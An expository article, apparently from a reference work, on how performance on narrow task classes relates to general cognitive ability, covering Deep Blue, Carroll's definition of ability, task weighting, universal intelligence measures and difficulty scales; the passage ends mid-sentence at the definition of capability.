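# Cognitive ability and attainment: what performance on a narrow class of tasks says about general ability

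## What ability, attainment and task classes are

Cognitive ability is a property of a person, an animal or a machine that lets it perform well across a class of information-processing tasks, including tasks for which it had no preparation. Attainment is the level of performance that the person, animal or machine has reached on one specific task, by whatever means. Ability has to be inferred from attainment, which tests measure directly. Researchers study this inference in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits, and more recently in the evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI). The inference is least secure when it concerns general ability, meaning ability over a very broad class of cognitive tasks, because a system can score very highly on one kind of task and still fail easy tasks of another kind.

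### Chess as a measure of intellect

Chess is the example that AI researchers made famous. Good players had long been considered intelligent in general, and the first people to program computers took that reputation seriously. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who in 1950 published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, started from the common belief that the game requires thinking. He argued that a machine that solved the problem of chess would force people either to admit that machines can think or to restrict what they mean by "thinking". The historian Ensmenger (2011) tells this story in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*. The title goes back to the mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 defended his use of expensive Soviet computer time by comparing chess to the fruit fly on which geneticists experiment.

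In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon went further than Shannon, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The slides of Ensmenger's talk *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (2011) attribute the sentence to Simon alone.

The programs that mastered chess did it by search. Chess is finite, so in principle a machine can lay out every possible sequence of moves as a tree, mark the end points as wins, draws and losses, and work backwards to the best move now. In practice the tree is far too big. On Ensmenger's averages of 38 legal moves at each of 84 half-moves, it has 38^84 branches, or about 10^133. A program using the minimax algorithm therefore looks only some way ahead, values the positions it reaches, and assumes that each side will choose its own best move. Fast hardware and good ways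 of skipping unpromising branches made this method strong enough for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

Deep Blue could only play chess. Chollet (2019) remarks in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that in the 1970s it was not obvious that a chess program would compete with people only at chess. By 1997 this was clear. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess research produced very strong players but little theory, and drew researchers away from methods that might have generalised. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described the difficulty more exactly when he said that chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others" (quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Artificial Intelligence*).

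Chollet, an AI researcher at Google when he wrote, thinks capable people expected more because they carried over an inference that is sound for human beings. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it through a general capacity that would also have served for many other skills. Playing chess well is therefore good evidence of that capacity in a person. A program can instead play well because engineers put what they know about the game into it, and then the intelligence on display is largely the engineers'. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, thinks it fair to say that the team behind Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer, defeated Kasparov.

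Chollet's inference is probably too confident even for people. Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, points out that psychometricians needed decades to separate specialised skill from general ability in human subjects, some of whom have one exceptional skill but struggle with most other problems. The inference is still usually correct for people, although it failed completely for Deep Blue.

### Instances, classes, difficulty and breadth

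To say what went wrong with chess requires a few terms. An instance is one problem or item that a system either solves or fails: a chess position with a best move to find, a sum, a question about a paragraph. A task class is a defined set of instances together with a rule for how often each one turns up in a test. People tend to forget the rule. Hernández-Orallo's formula for average performance makes it explicit:

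Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

π is the system, M is the set of instances and μ is a single instance, and the sum runs over every μ in M. p(μ) is the probability that the test includes that instance, and R(π, μ) is the system's result on it. E is the expected value, used because many systems can give different answers to the same instance. If R is 1 for a solved instance and 0 for a failed one, Φ is the success rate.

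Two testers who agree on the set of tasks, M, but disagree on p, the weight given to each task, will report different scores for the same system. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of AI research teams, which often choose which problems from a collection to test their own method on. They report an average, but their p favours the method's strengths so heavily that the figure is closer to its best-case performance.

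Difficulty is a number attached to each instance that expresses how much it demands of the solver. Breadth is how many different kinds of task a class contains. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *The Arrangement of Abilities*, likens difficulty to the height of a task and treats breadth separately, which is useful because the two vary independently. Chess, for example, is narrow but very difficult. An office assistant's morning tasks, such as finding a file, interpreting an ambiguous message and rebooking a room, form a broad class that is mostly easy.

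In these terms, Deep Blue's attainment was a level of performance near the top of a narrow class of tasks, chess, in which performance ranges widely. Simon and his colleagues had drawn a conclusion about breadth of ability from the level of performance in chess.

### Carroll's definition of ability

In a chapter of *The Influence of Cognitive Psychology on Testing* (Ronning, Glover and colleagues, 1987), John B. Carroll, a psychologist who studied the structure of human abilities, complained that his field had never properly defined ability. The dictionary definition was circular, since it defined ability as being able to do something and "able" as having sufficient ability. Carroll reasoned that, for psychological measurement, the "something" must be a class of tasks. Saying that a person has musical ability, for example, means expecting them to perform well on a variety of musical tasks.

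Tasks within a class differ in difficulty. Sinking a basketball is harder from far away than from close up, and Bach's Inventions are mostly easier to play than Debussy. Carroll's 1993 survey, *Human Cognitive Abilities*, defines an ability in terms of the level of difficulty at which someone succeeds on a specified class of tasks.

The definition of an ability needs both a level of difficulty and a class of tasks. A level alone, such as seven out of ten, doesn't specify which tasks it applies to, and a class alone, such as spelling or spatial reasoning, leaves open how good anybody is at it. So each claim about an ability implies both a level and how broad the class is, even when the speaker mentions only one. For example, "This system has superhuman reasoning ability" includes a level ("superhuman"), but the speaker has not defined the class of tasks that "reasoning" refers to.

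The definition also assumes that successes line up with difficulty, because otherwise there would be no single level at which someone succeeds. In the 1987 chapter, Carroll wrote that people who can do the harder tasks must have a uniformly higher probability of passing the easier ones than people who cannot, and that people who fail the easy tasks must fail the hard ones too. He credited the idea to David Walker, a Scottish educational psychologist who published on it between 1931 and 1940. Walker called a test that met the condition "unig" and one that did not "hig", from higgledy-piggledy. As an example of a test that he believed measured one ability, Carroll used an old test of pitch discrimination with ten sets of ten items. The condition probably holds more easily in such a narrow test than in one that mixes many kinds of item.

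Carroll's usage is looser in one respect than the definition at the head of this section. He let "ability" cover both aptitude (a capacity for future achievement) and achievement (performance already acquired), because the evidence for both is observed performance. In defining ability, he considered it irrelevant whether the performance came from constitution or learning. By that standard, Deep Blue had a great deal of an ability, since it succeeded at extreme levels of difficulty on a well-defined class of tasks, though it lacked breadth.

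A stricter definition counts performance as cognitive ability only if it extends to instances the performer was not prepared for. Under this definition, it is debatable whether Deep Blue had chess ability or only chess attainment. It could play positions that nobody had shown it, but engineers had designed the entire machine for chess, and it is disputed whether scores can ever separate ability from that kind of preparation.

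### Tasks as instruments, abilities as constructs

Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* distinguishes two ways to test AI systems. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system performs a particular task that somebody wants done. Ability-oriented evaluation describes what a system can do, or can learn to do, across tasks its designers did not have in mind.

The two approaches rest on different ideas of what AI is for. Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, described the field in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, and researchers can check progress towards that goal against a list of tasks. Hernández-Orallo contrasts this with the goal of making machines that do tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for. A list of completed tasks could not show that a machine had reached this second goal, because by then somebody has prepared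 a machine for each task on the list.

Someone who needs a machine to read postcodes should test it only on postcodes. Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure exactly when handling that task, as specified, is the system's whole purpose, and Hernández-Orallo gives engineering and medicine as areas where task-oriented testing is correct. It is a mistake, though, to treat the postcode result as evidence of general reading ability.

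Hernández-Orallo treats a task as an instrument and an ability as a construct. Anyone can read the result off an instrument, but a construct is a property that researchers propose to explain a pattern of results, and they have to argue for it. Carroll's chapter in Ronning and colleagues shows how easily people skip that argument. If all the items in a test involve spelling, people call it a test of spelling ability, and the name suggests that there is exactly one such ability, which the items alone cannot guarantee. Carroll noted that the evidence was already against a single spatial ability, and that there seemed to be several.

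Hernández-Orallo adds that an ability is necessary but not sufficient for the tasks it covers. Driving, for example, requires spatial ability, but a person with plenty of it may still drive badly. A tester can therefore infer spatial ability from good driving, but can't infer a lack of it from bad driving. For machines, even the inference from good performance is doubtful, because a machine may have found a way to do the task without the ability.

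In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote a program of fewer than a thousand lines to answer certain kinds of IQ question that they had looked at beforehand, and tried it on twelve published IQ tests. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged 96, against a human average of about 100. Sanghi and Dowe stated that the program was not intelligent. It got an ordinary human score without the construct that explains such scores in people. Hernández-Orallo argues that a century of research linking test items to abilities used only human subjects, so nobody knows whether an item measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. For that reason, *Measuring Cognitive Abilities of Machines, Humans and Non-Human Animals* (Hernandez-Orallo, Dowe and Hernandez-Lloreda, 2012) proposed to rebuild the subject with definitions of task and difficulty that would apply to any individual or group, biological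 or artificial.

A person's score on one cognitive test contains some information about their scores on others, because human scores on different cognitive tests correlate positively, a pattern that psychologists summarise as the g factor. *The Arrangement of Abilities* claims that work at the level of particular tasks predicts nothing beyond the tasks already tested, which is too strong for people. For a newly built machine, nobody can rely on a similar correlation until somebody has tested enough machines of its kind.

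### From a task to an ability by degrees

The line between a task and an ability is blurry. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could play one chess ending, king and rook against king, without human help. That ending can be treated as a class of tasks. Merging it with every other kind of chess position produces the class that Deep Blue mastered. Merging chess with many other games produces something like the class behind the General Game Playing competition, which began in 2005 and gives entrants the rules of each game only when play starts. If the merging continued until the class included all cognitive tasks, the corresponding ability would be general intelligence.

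Merging task classes produces a more general class, and a system that performs well across the merged class has a more general ability than one that performs well on only part of it. There is no point in this process at which a task becomes an ability. Hernández-Orallo contrasts the two for the sake of exposition but allows for "a more gradual view" in which task classes run from specific to general. The contrast is still useful at the ends of the scale, where people make claims like Simon's. In the middle, specifying the task class is more informative than arguing over whether competence at board games, for example, is "really" an ability.

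A system can also cover a merged class by combining separate programs. For example, a robot could contain a chess program and a bridge program, and use a camera to recognise which table it is sitting at. It would then perform well on chess and bridge together. Hernández-Orallo calls this the big-switch approach. Carroll's definition disregards where performance comes from, so by that definition the robot's ability is broader than that of either program. By the stricter definition, the robot has two attainments and a switch, and it cannot play draughts. A test that contains only chess and bridge could not reveal this limitation. In 2016, before general-purpose language models, Hernández-Orallo listed machine successes from arithmetic to poker and wrote that no single system could do all of them or learn to. He doubted that a big switch could join more than a few.

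Breadth was limited even where organisers had tried to test for it. He noted that many good players in the General Game Playing competition would have been helpless at the Atari video games that researchers used as another test of general competence, and vice versa.

### Two ways of having more ability, and two invented systems

"More able" can mean that a system solves harder instances of the same class of tasks, or that it solves instances of more kinds. Grading by difficulty applies to a gradient ability, which a system holds to a degree that shows in how difficult the instances are that it can solve across the class. Grading by breadth compares the classes themselves, so skill at games in general is a more general ability than skill at chess. A system can gain a great deal in one respect and nothing in the other. Deep Blue's engineers, for example, spent years improving its chess without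 extending its ability to other kinds of task.

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, illustrate the difference. Suppose there are two kinds of task, X and Y, each with instances spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. System A solves every instance of both kinds up to difficulty 6 and none above it. System B solves every instance of X, but solves Y only up to difficulty 2.

| Test | System A | System B |
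|---|---|---|
| X only | 60% | 100% |
| Y only | 60% | 20% |
| Half X, half Y | 60% | 60% |

A tester who has only X concludes that B is much better than the other system, while a tester who has only Y concludes that B is worse by the same margin, even though both measured correctly.

The half-and-half row follows from the formula for average performance. If a share w of the test is X and the rest is Y, B scores 100w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 80w per cent, while A scores 60 per cent for any w. The two are level at w = ½, and B ranks above A if w is larger and below A if it is smaller. The ranking on the merged class therefore depends entirely on the chosen mix of X and Y.

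Carroll's definition gives A and B clear levels when the class is X alone or Y alone. A's level is 6 on both, while B's is 10 on X and 2 on Y. On the merged class, A's level is still 6, but B has no level. B solves an X instance of difficulty 9 and fails a Y instance of difficulty 3, a pattern that Walker's condition rules out. Its 60% score on the even mix does not correspond to any difficulty at which its successes stop.

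The example assumes that both kinds of task share one scale of difficulty, so that a 6 in X is as hard as a 6 in Y. For real tests, that assumption needs evidence. The example also gives the reader full knowledge of both systems, which a tester seldom has. Someone who saw only the X results and assumed that performance on Y would be about the same would be exactly right about A but would overestimate B by 80 percentage points.

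## Defining the class of tasks a claim covers

Suppose somebody claims that a system can handle routine office work. Before testing this, a tester has to write the claim down, decide which tasks it covers, and choose a rule for sampling instances of those tasks. The phrase "routine office work" doesn't specify whether telephone calls are included, or whether rebooking a room should come up as often as checking an invoice. Each decision the tester makes on these points changes what the score means.

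Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, recommend defining an ability as a set or distribution of tasks with a scoring system, and only then working out how to present the tasks to a particular person, animal or machine. Most test designers have instead collected items first and taken the ability to be whatever the items measure. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that people also designed thermometers before anyone knew exactly what temperature was. Thermometers turned out to measure a single quantity, but a collection of test items may not.

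### Drawing instances and weighting them

The rule for drawing instances can decide which ability a task requires. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes a task in which researchers showed a bottlenose dolphin two panels of dots and rewarded it for choosing the one with fewer. In the paper's version, a random procedure picks the number and size of the dots. If all the dots were the same size, an animal could succeed by choosing the panel with less black on it, without judging number. At the other extreme, the paper lists a task whose correct answer is always the same text, so a system only needs to memorise it.

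The rule for drawing instances determines p, the probability of each instance in the previous section's formula for average performance. Changing these probabilities changes what the tester is measuring, even if every task stays the same.

The mix of tasks in a test can greatly change a system's score. For example, system A scores 60% on both X and Y, while system B scores 100% on X and 20% on Y. If a share w of the test is X and the rest is Y, A scores 60% whatever the value of w, while B scores 20% plus 80% times w.

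| Share of X (w) | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 28% |

All three rows are correct, but each describes a different class of tasks. A buyer whose work is nine-tenths X should prefer B, and a buyer whose work is nine-tenths Y should prefer A by an equally wide margin. Neither learns much from hearing that the systems tied on an even mix. Separate scores for X and Y would help both buyers, because each could then apply their own w.

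Testers often set weights without meaning to. If a test has 900 items of kind X and 100 of kind Y, and the tester reports the percentage correct, then w is 0.9. The units of the score can have the same effect. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of averaging two problems, one with results between 0 and 1 and the other with results between 0 and 10,000, where the second dominates. That may be what the tester wants if both results are sums of money, but usually the tester has to rescale them before averaging. One way is to set a level of acceptable performance for each task and count how often the system reaches it.

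A tester need not pick items with the same probabilities that define the class. Suppose the class is 90% X and the tester can give only 20 items. A random draw would contain two Y items on average, too few to measure performance on Y well. The tester can instead draw ten of each kind and weight the results by the class's proportions. B's expected result is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92%. The unweighted average of the same 20 items would be 60%, which would be correct only for a class split evenly between X and Y. Hernández-Orallo recommends this kind of sampling, in which the tester groups similar exercises and makes sure that small groups get enough items.

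### Lists of abilities and samples of work

A claim about general ability has to cover a class of tasks too broad to list one by one. Many testers instead start from a taxonomy, a structured list of abilities, and collect tasks under each heading.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the best-known taxonomy of human abilities, has three levels. The g factor is at the top, ten broad abilities are in the middle, and many narrow abilities are at the bottom. The broad abilities are fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems), crystallised intelligence (using acquired knowledge), quantitative reasoning, reading and writing, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed, and reaction or decision speed.

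Psychologists derived these groups from correlations between people's test scores, which makes them awkward to use for testing machines. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hernández-Orallo warns that a human taxonomy may join essentially different things merely because they go together in our species, or separate similar things because different modules or genes handle them in people. Human expectations can transfer badly to machines. In board games, for example, computers took about 20 years to get from superhuman chess to human-level Go, and engineers used a completely different approach to get there.

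The chapter presents a list of 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo and Vold had put together for both people and machines. They merged psychological taxonomies with the main topics of animal-cognition research and several lists of areas in AI. They kept two abilities apart if a system, natural or artificial, could conceivably master one while failing at the other. The result was:

- memory processes
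- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning and sequential decisions
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- modelling other minds and social interaction
- metacognition (judging one's own abilities and chances of success)

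The criterion suits the problem of uneven systems much better than human correlations do, because it directly concerns whether a system could succeed at one thing and fail at another. It still depends on what the people drawing up the list could imagine. They also had to limit the list, so they left out smell, for example, and dropped processing speed because they didn't consider it properly an ability.

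No taxonomy supplies the weights p, so the tester has to choose them. Giving each of the 14 headings equal weight makes visual and auditory processing together 2/14 of cognition, or about 14%. If the compilers had merged those two into a single heading, "perception", the share would have been 1/13, or about 8%, with no change in the tasks. Hernández-Orallo also thinks it is hard to build a test that measures only one of the abilities in every kind of subject, so he expects each test to draw on several.

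When the tasks are a sample of real work, their weights can come from data about the workforce. Labour statisticians already maintain catalogues of jobs. O*NET-SOC, which the OECD chapter reviews, has more than 1,000 occupational titles in 23 major groups, and ESCO has about 3,000 occupations and 13,500 skills. A tester could draw occupations in proportion to the number of people who do them, and then draw tasks from each occupation. Weighting by wages instead of headcount would give surgeons more weight relative to cleaners, and could greatly raise or lower the score of a system like B.

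Job catalogues, too, omit abilities that employers take for granted, such as understanding an order from the boss. A machine may lack exactly these abilities, which nobody thought to list because every human applicant has them. The class also changes over time. Hernández-Orallo expects people and machines to take on new tasks as AI spreads, so a sample of today's work describes one economy at one date. That is a minor drawback for a claim about usefulness in employment, for which a sample of work is probably the best class available, but such a sample is a poor basis for comparing a machine with a chimpanzee.

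### All computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) wanted a class of tasks that did not depend on human culture. They define an agent as anything that receives observations and rewards and sends back actions, and an environment as whatever produces those observations and rewards. The class includes every environment whose behaviour follows probabilities that a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Chess fits this scheme, as does a game of guessing how many heads two tossed coins will show.

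There are infinitely many such environments, so equal weights are impossible. Legg and Hutter weighted them by simplicity:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over all the environments in the class. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. The formula is average performance again, with V as the result and 2^(−K) in place of the probability p. Each additional bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits.

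Legg and Hutter weighted environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligence test may ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that favor simple explanations to be right on average, and the weighting has that effect. Simplicity is different from ease, since a very complex environment can still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

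Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns a high reward in chess, which is one environment with a small weight, and can do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would outrank it, because such a program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. The weights alone produce this ordering, which is the one most people want from a measure of general ability.

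One difficulty is that nobody can compute K. Legg and Hutter reply that they were proposing a definition, which testers could approximate by sampling environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Attempts at practical tests have had mixed results. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe a prototype, built on related principles, that gave people and some standard learning programs the same exercises through different interfaces. The people did not clearly beat the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo suggest that, among other reasons, the class of environments may have been too narrow and the patterns too simple, and they accept that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly.

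Other critics object to how heavily the weights favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text. Unless the reference machine has an unusually compact language, environments that take longer than that to describe have little effect on the score, and these must include nearly all the work people do for a living. Hernández-Orallo adds that most environments in the class don't discriminate between agents, since all agents will score the same or get stuck after a few steps.

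The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians can often ignore such a constant, but K is an exponent in this formula, so a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. In 2007 Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

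Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the measure can depend on the choice of reference machine. They described an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, and gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short description and therefore a huge weight. Depending on the machine, any computable policy, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless somebody finds a natural reference machine.

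One could exclude perverse machines, for instance by requiring that the chosen machine and some standard one can each simulate the other with a short program. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this only moves the arbitrary choice to the standard machine. That is correct, but a tester who uses an ordinary programming language is still in a much better position than the worst case suggests. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing w for infinitely many kinds of task at once.

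*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. The appeal certainly has a gap, because even if reasoners should prefer simple hypotheses, it doesn't follow that the tasks they meet occur in proportion to their simplicity. Hernández-Orallo partly defends the appeal by arguing that the problems we face come from physical laws and living creatures, which seldom produce patternless ones. This makes some preference for simplicity plausible, but it hardly justifies a factor of exactly two per bit.

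### The no-free-lunch theorems

Some people think that the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, rule out general ability. Wolpert's 1996 theorem is about learners, which are methods that are given some correctly labeled examples and have to predict the labels of others. Averaged over all possible problems with two labels, every learner labels exactly half of the unseen examples correctly.

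Suppose, for example, that there are four yes-or-no questions and a learner has seen the answers to three. Of the sixteen possible patterns of answers, two match what the learner has seen, one with yes as the fourth answer and one with no. If all sixteen patterns are equally likely, the first three answers give no information about the fourth, and every method of guessing it is right half the time.

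The result assumes equal likelihood, which is a choice of p. Legg and Hutter answered the objection that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible by saying that it does not apply to them, because they had not given all environments the same weight. Hernández-Orallo also notes that the theorem would require a problem and its exact opposite to be equally probable, which he finds implausible for real problems.

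Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested the assumption on data. Random data has so little structure that at most one in 512 random strings of bits has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. If the labels in real problems were random, they could almost never be compressed much. The researchers used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, and for two standard image collections they rejected the hypothesis of random labelling with extremely high confidence. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks did well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their error on new cases, although the tables contained nothing resembling a picture.

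People tend to collect datasets they expect to learn something from, so these datasets may be more patterned than problems in general. But the objection would hold only if the problems outside these datasets were as patternless as coin tosses.

Another no-free-lunch theorem, which does not assume that all problems are equally likely, shows that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly while another learner does perfectly. No system can therefore be best at everything. But general ability only requires good performance over a very broad class of tasks with stated weights, so a system can have it and still fail at some of those tasks. The theorems do not determine how large an advantage a good general method can have. Hernández-Orallo notes that the advantage seems to be very small in optimisation, the search for the best solution among many.

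### Classes that look broad and are narrow

A long list of tests can contain few kinds of task. Machine-learning researchers have usually compared their methods on 10 or 20 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection. The datasets cover many subjects, but in most of them the task is to predict a label or a number from the other entries in a row of a table. A method that does well on all 20 has shown skill mainly at one format. Fifty multiple-choice exams, from anatomy to tax law, would have the same weakness. They would require different knowledge, but every question would be complete and would list the correct answer among its options, so the exams would not test whether a system notices missing information.

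A test's format can also leave out part of the ability it is supposed to measure. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of the planning competition, where AI programs solve many kinds of planning problems. The programs don't have to work out that a problem calls for planning, because the organisers have already decided this. An office assistant who planned well only when told to plan would do the job badly.

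Counting benchmarks therefore exaggerates breadth. If 18 of the 20 benchmarks in a suite are variations on X and the other two are Y, B averages 92% and A averages 60%, as in the top row of the table, but B now appears to be better across a broad range of tasks. A tester can guard against this by grouping benchmarks by similarity and deciding how much weight each group deserves. But similarity is hard to judge in advance, and two benchmarks that seem alike to a person may be quite different for a machine.

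A harder problem is a system that switches between separate programs, like the robot that played both chess and bridge. Legg and Hutter describe a computer with a separate algorithm for each of four tasks: finding patterns in shapes, continuing number sequences, solving verbal analogies and writing poems. It might get a respectable IQ score, as Sanghi and Dowe's small program did, but be nearly useless at anything else.

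Changing the weights does not expose such a system. Suppose an engineer joins a program that solves every X to a program that solves every Y. The combination scores 100% on each kind, and therefore 100% overall whatever w is, so it looks stronger than A and just as even. Engineers now rely on fewer designs, and Goldblum and colleagues observe that a single type of neural network, the transformer, can handle tasks that once needed specially designed methods. This does not help much, because an engineer can still train a separate transformer for each task and put a switch in front of them.

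Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent works inside, even if it uses a gigantic table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of environments. That is reasonable for their class of environments, which is infinite, so no engineer could write a separate program for each one. It is riskier for a tester with a short list of tasks. If the claim covers only X and Y, a program that joins one for X to one for Y satisfies it completely, and how it was built is irrelevant. If the claim is about cognitive tasks in general, the class has to include kinds of task for which the engineer supplied no program.

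## Scaling difficulty and estimating ability

With a defined class of tasks, a tester can report the share of instances a system solves. To report an ability in Carroll's sense, the tester also needs a number for each instance's difficulty. The example of systems A and B assumed these numbers, but real instances come without them. A tester can work out difficulty from properties of the instance, how many people or machines fail it, how long a skilled person takes to solve it, or how raters score it against a written rubric. These methods often differ on which of two instances is harder.

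### Difficulty from the instance itself

Sometimes a property of an instance seems to predict its difficulty. Long sums, for example, are harder than short ones. In Elithorn's perceptual mazes, the player looks for the route through a lattice that collects the most dots, and the size of the lattice, the density of the dots and the length of the route all seem to affect difficulty. When researchers gave 23 of these mazes to 496 people, about 13% tended to fail more on the supposedly easy mazes than on the hard ones. Those people may have used a strategy that suits certain mazes, such as staying near the middle. The difficulty scale may also have left out something that makes a maze hard.

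An obvious measure of difficulty can also be nearly useless for predicting success. In the odour span task, a rat has to tell a new smell from those it has already met, and the number of smells to remember grows during the session. If memory load determined how hard a trial was, success should fall steadily as this number grows. But in an experiment with up to 72 smells, most of the ten rats succeeded about equally often throughout. A difficulty scale is a hypothesis about what makes instances hard, and test results can count against it.

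The C-test, which Hernández-Orallo developed in the late 1990s, takes its scale from the theory of computation. Each item is a series of letters to continue. The series a, d, g, j continues with m and has difficulty 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because it interleaves two simpler series, and has difficulty 12. These numbers are values of Levin's Kt, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin:

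Kt(x) = min [ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p)]

Here x is the series, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, t(p) is the number of steps p takes to run, and the minimum is over all programs p that print x. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gives a value of 30, and so does a 25-bit program that runs for 32 steps.

Kt adds a program's length to the logarithm of its running time because of a search method that Levin published in 1973. Someone looking for an unknown program that prints x can run all possible programs side by side, halving a program's share of the running time for each extra bit of its length. A program of length ℓ that needs t steps then finishes after roughly 2^ℓ × t steps of the whole search, and the logarithm of that number is ℓ + log₂ t. One more unit of Kt therefore means about twice as much searching. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable, because the running time counts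 and the search can stop. It still depends on the choice of reference machine.

When 48 people took 35 of these items, they failed mostly on the ones with high Kt, even though nobody had used human results to calculate the difficulties. That is good evidence for the scale, at least on letter series. *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (Hernández-Orallo, 2017) extends the idea to tasks in general by defining difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find the simplest acceptable policy, where a policy is a way of doing the task.

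A task has no definite difficulty until the tester sets a standard for acceptable performance. Translating a letter well enough for the reader to get the gist is much easier than translating it for publication.

The meaning of difficulty is less clear for a single instance. Hernández-Orallo compares sorting the letters g, a, b, c, d, e, f with sorting g, d, a, e, f, c, b. Judging the first easier because only the g is out of place assumes something about the methods solvers use, since a method that ignores the existing order spends the same effort on both. An instance also has a difficulty only as a member of a large class, because if it were the only instance, the simplest policy would be to memorise its answer.

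### Difficulty for whom

The other common approach uses no theory. The tester gives the items to a population and counts the failures, so an item that 80% fail counts as harder than one that 30% fail. The ranking is correct for that population, but someone outside it may find the same items hard for different reasons.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that our ancestors' brains evolved to see and move well over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard. Engineers have since made a great deal of progress on perception, but how easy a task is for people is still a poor guide to how easy it will be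 for a machine.

This can happen within a single task. In an experiment on recognising objects, the experimenters showed a distorted picture of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second and then asked which of two clear pictures matched it. Later researchers derived each trial's difficulty from the kind and amount of distortion. At every difficulty level within the easiest trials, people and macaques were right more than 60% of the time (guessing would give 50%). None of the six neural networks tested did so consistently, although some did well overall.

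The way designers choose questions for psychological tests adds to the problem. A question that everyone answers correctly doesn't help rank people, so designers remove it. The remaining questions cover only the range of difficulty over which people differ. The discarded questions may be the most informative ones for testing a machine, since it may fail some of them.

A tester could instead measure failure rates in a population of machines. Such a population is hard to define because developers constantly release new systems, many of them closely related. An item that most systems failed last year may be solved by most systems this year. A scale like Kt avoids this problem, but testers cannot calculate Kt for a task such as rebooking a room for an annoyed colleague.

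### The characteristic curve and capability

Suppose that a tester has overcome all this and has a trustworthy difficulty for every instance. Half the instances at each difficulty are X and half are Y. Since system B fails every Y above 2, the success rates are:

| Difficulty | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Above 2, up to 6 | 100% | 50% |
| Above 6, up to 10 | 0% | 50% |

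The two systems tied at 60% because the instances were spread evenly over the scale, which is true of few tests. A mostly easy test might have 50% of its instances in the lowest band, 40% in the middle and 10% at the top, while a mostly hard one might have 10%, 20% and 70%.

| Test | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly easy | 90% | 75% |
| Evenly spread | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly hard | 30% | 55% |

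All three tests have equal amounts of X and Y. The ranking changes only because the number of instances at each difficulty changes, and a reader can't tell this from the percentages alone.

A system's characteristic curve, which plots its success rate against difficulty, removes this dependence. Its height at difficulty h, written ψ(h), is the share of instances of that difficulty that the system solves, so testing 200 such instances instead of 20 affects only the precision of the estimate. A's curve stays at 100% until difficulty 6 and then drops to 0. B's curve drops to 50% at difficulty 2 and stays there.

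Capability is the area under this curve:

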